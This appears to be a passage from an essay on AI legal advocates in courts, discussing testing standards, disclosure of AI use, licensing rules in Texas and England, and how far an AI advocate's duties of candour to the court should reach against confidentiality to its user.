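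A minimum standard would have to require testing AI advocates with ordinary users, not just on prepared files. There is currently little evidence to base such a standard on. A review by a Cambridge academic found that the justice system measures whether AI makes it more efficient, but not whether it helps people with their legal problems (Jones 2026, *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*). A standard that is expensive to meet could also drive out free tools and leave their users without help.

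Disclosing AI tools can even hurt the weaker party. If the tenant discloses using a poor model, the landlord's AI advocate could exploit that model's known weaknesses in negotiation, although a judge might also read the tenant's claim more carefully.

Requiring both parties to use the same model would be hard to enforce, because either could consult a different one at home. It would also leave both advocates with the same blind spots. A court could instead offer both parties a model without requiring them to use it. This would avoid the enforcement problem and still help the party whose own model is weaker.

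### Should software need a licence to give legal advice?

Most American states make it illegal to practise law without a licence, which can include giving advice on a particular person's case. Companies therefore tend to say their software provides information, not advice. When prosecutors in *Heppner* asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and recommended consulting one, but few users will stop asking after a reply like that. The ban discourages companies from offering a product whose results they take responsibility for, without keeping people from using chatbots in their cases.

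Texas relaxed its rule in 1999, after a federal judge had banned a program called Quicken Family Lawyer. The legislature exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. This made such tools legal without making anyone responsible for their quality.

In England, by contrast, anyone may give legal advice, but only authorised people and firms may conduct litigation for others. In 2025 the solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims courts. Named solicitors remain accountable for the system's work. When the regulator approved it, the system could not propose case law, because it might invent citations. This seems a better model than a disclaimer, since it makes someone who is able to check the work responsible for doing so. But Garfield works for creditors, and unless someone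 offers debtors a similar service, easing the rules could increase the number of well-drafted claims that nobody answers.

### An advocate that won't lie for its client

Developers could also build the duties of candour into the AI advocate. Some of these duties do not conflict with loyalty to the user. An invented case harms the client who cites it, so an AI advocate that looks up every citation serves both the court and its user. Warning the user that their story contradicts a document in the file also serves both, because the other side may have that document too.

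It is harder to decide whether AI advocates should have to disclose law that hurts their own side. A tenant's AI advocate may find a binding ruling that favours the landlord, whose own chatbot has missed it. A lawyer would have to disclose the ruling, but the tenant doesn't, and may reasonably ask why a chatbot should disclose more than the rules require. If only some AI advocates disclosed adverse law, people with weak cases would choose the others. A disclosure rule would therefore have to bind every party, or courts would have to look for the missing law themselves. A court could run a search on each filing and send both sides any binding cases that neither had mentioned. That would work even when an advocate withholds a case, and no advocate would have to act against its client.

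Courts can't search for facts that only the client has. In 1966 the law professor Monroe Freedman described a similar problem for criminal defence lawyers, who must learn everything the client knows, keep it confidential and be candid with the court, but can't always do all three. An AI advocate that reported its user would give up confidentiality, so users would tell it less.

Suppose 30 of 100 tenants have a message that damages their case. If the AI advocate keeps it confidential, all 30 upload it, and the advocate persuades 15 of them to drop the claim. Judges then decide 15 claims without seeing the message. If the advocate sends such messages to the court, perhaps only five tenants upload them, and judges decide 25 claims without that evidence. With these invented numbers, the more candid advocate leaves the court less well informed. The result would reverse if most people uploaded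 everything without thinking, but they would probably stop doing so after a few news stories about advocates sending damaging messages to courts.

A more workable limit is the one that already applies to lawyers. The AI advocate would keep its user's secrets and make the best honest case, but refuse to write any statement it has good reason to believe is false. A determined user could still start a new chat and leave out whatever exposed the false statement. The advocate also has to distinguish a lie from a memory that a document contradicts. If it is too suspicious, it will refuse to help an honest tenant whose landlord's inventory is wrong. It should first ask the tenant to explain the contradiction, as a good lawyer would.
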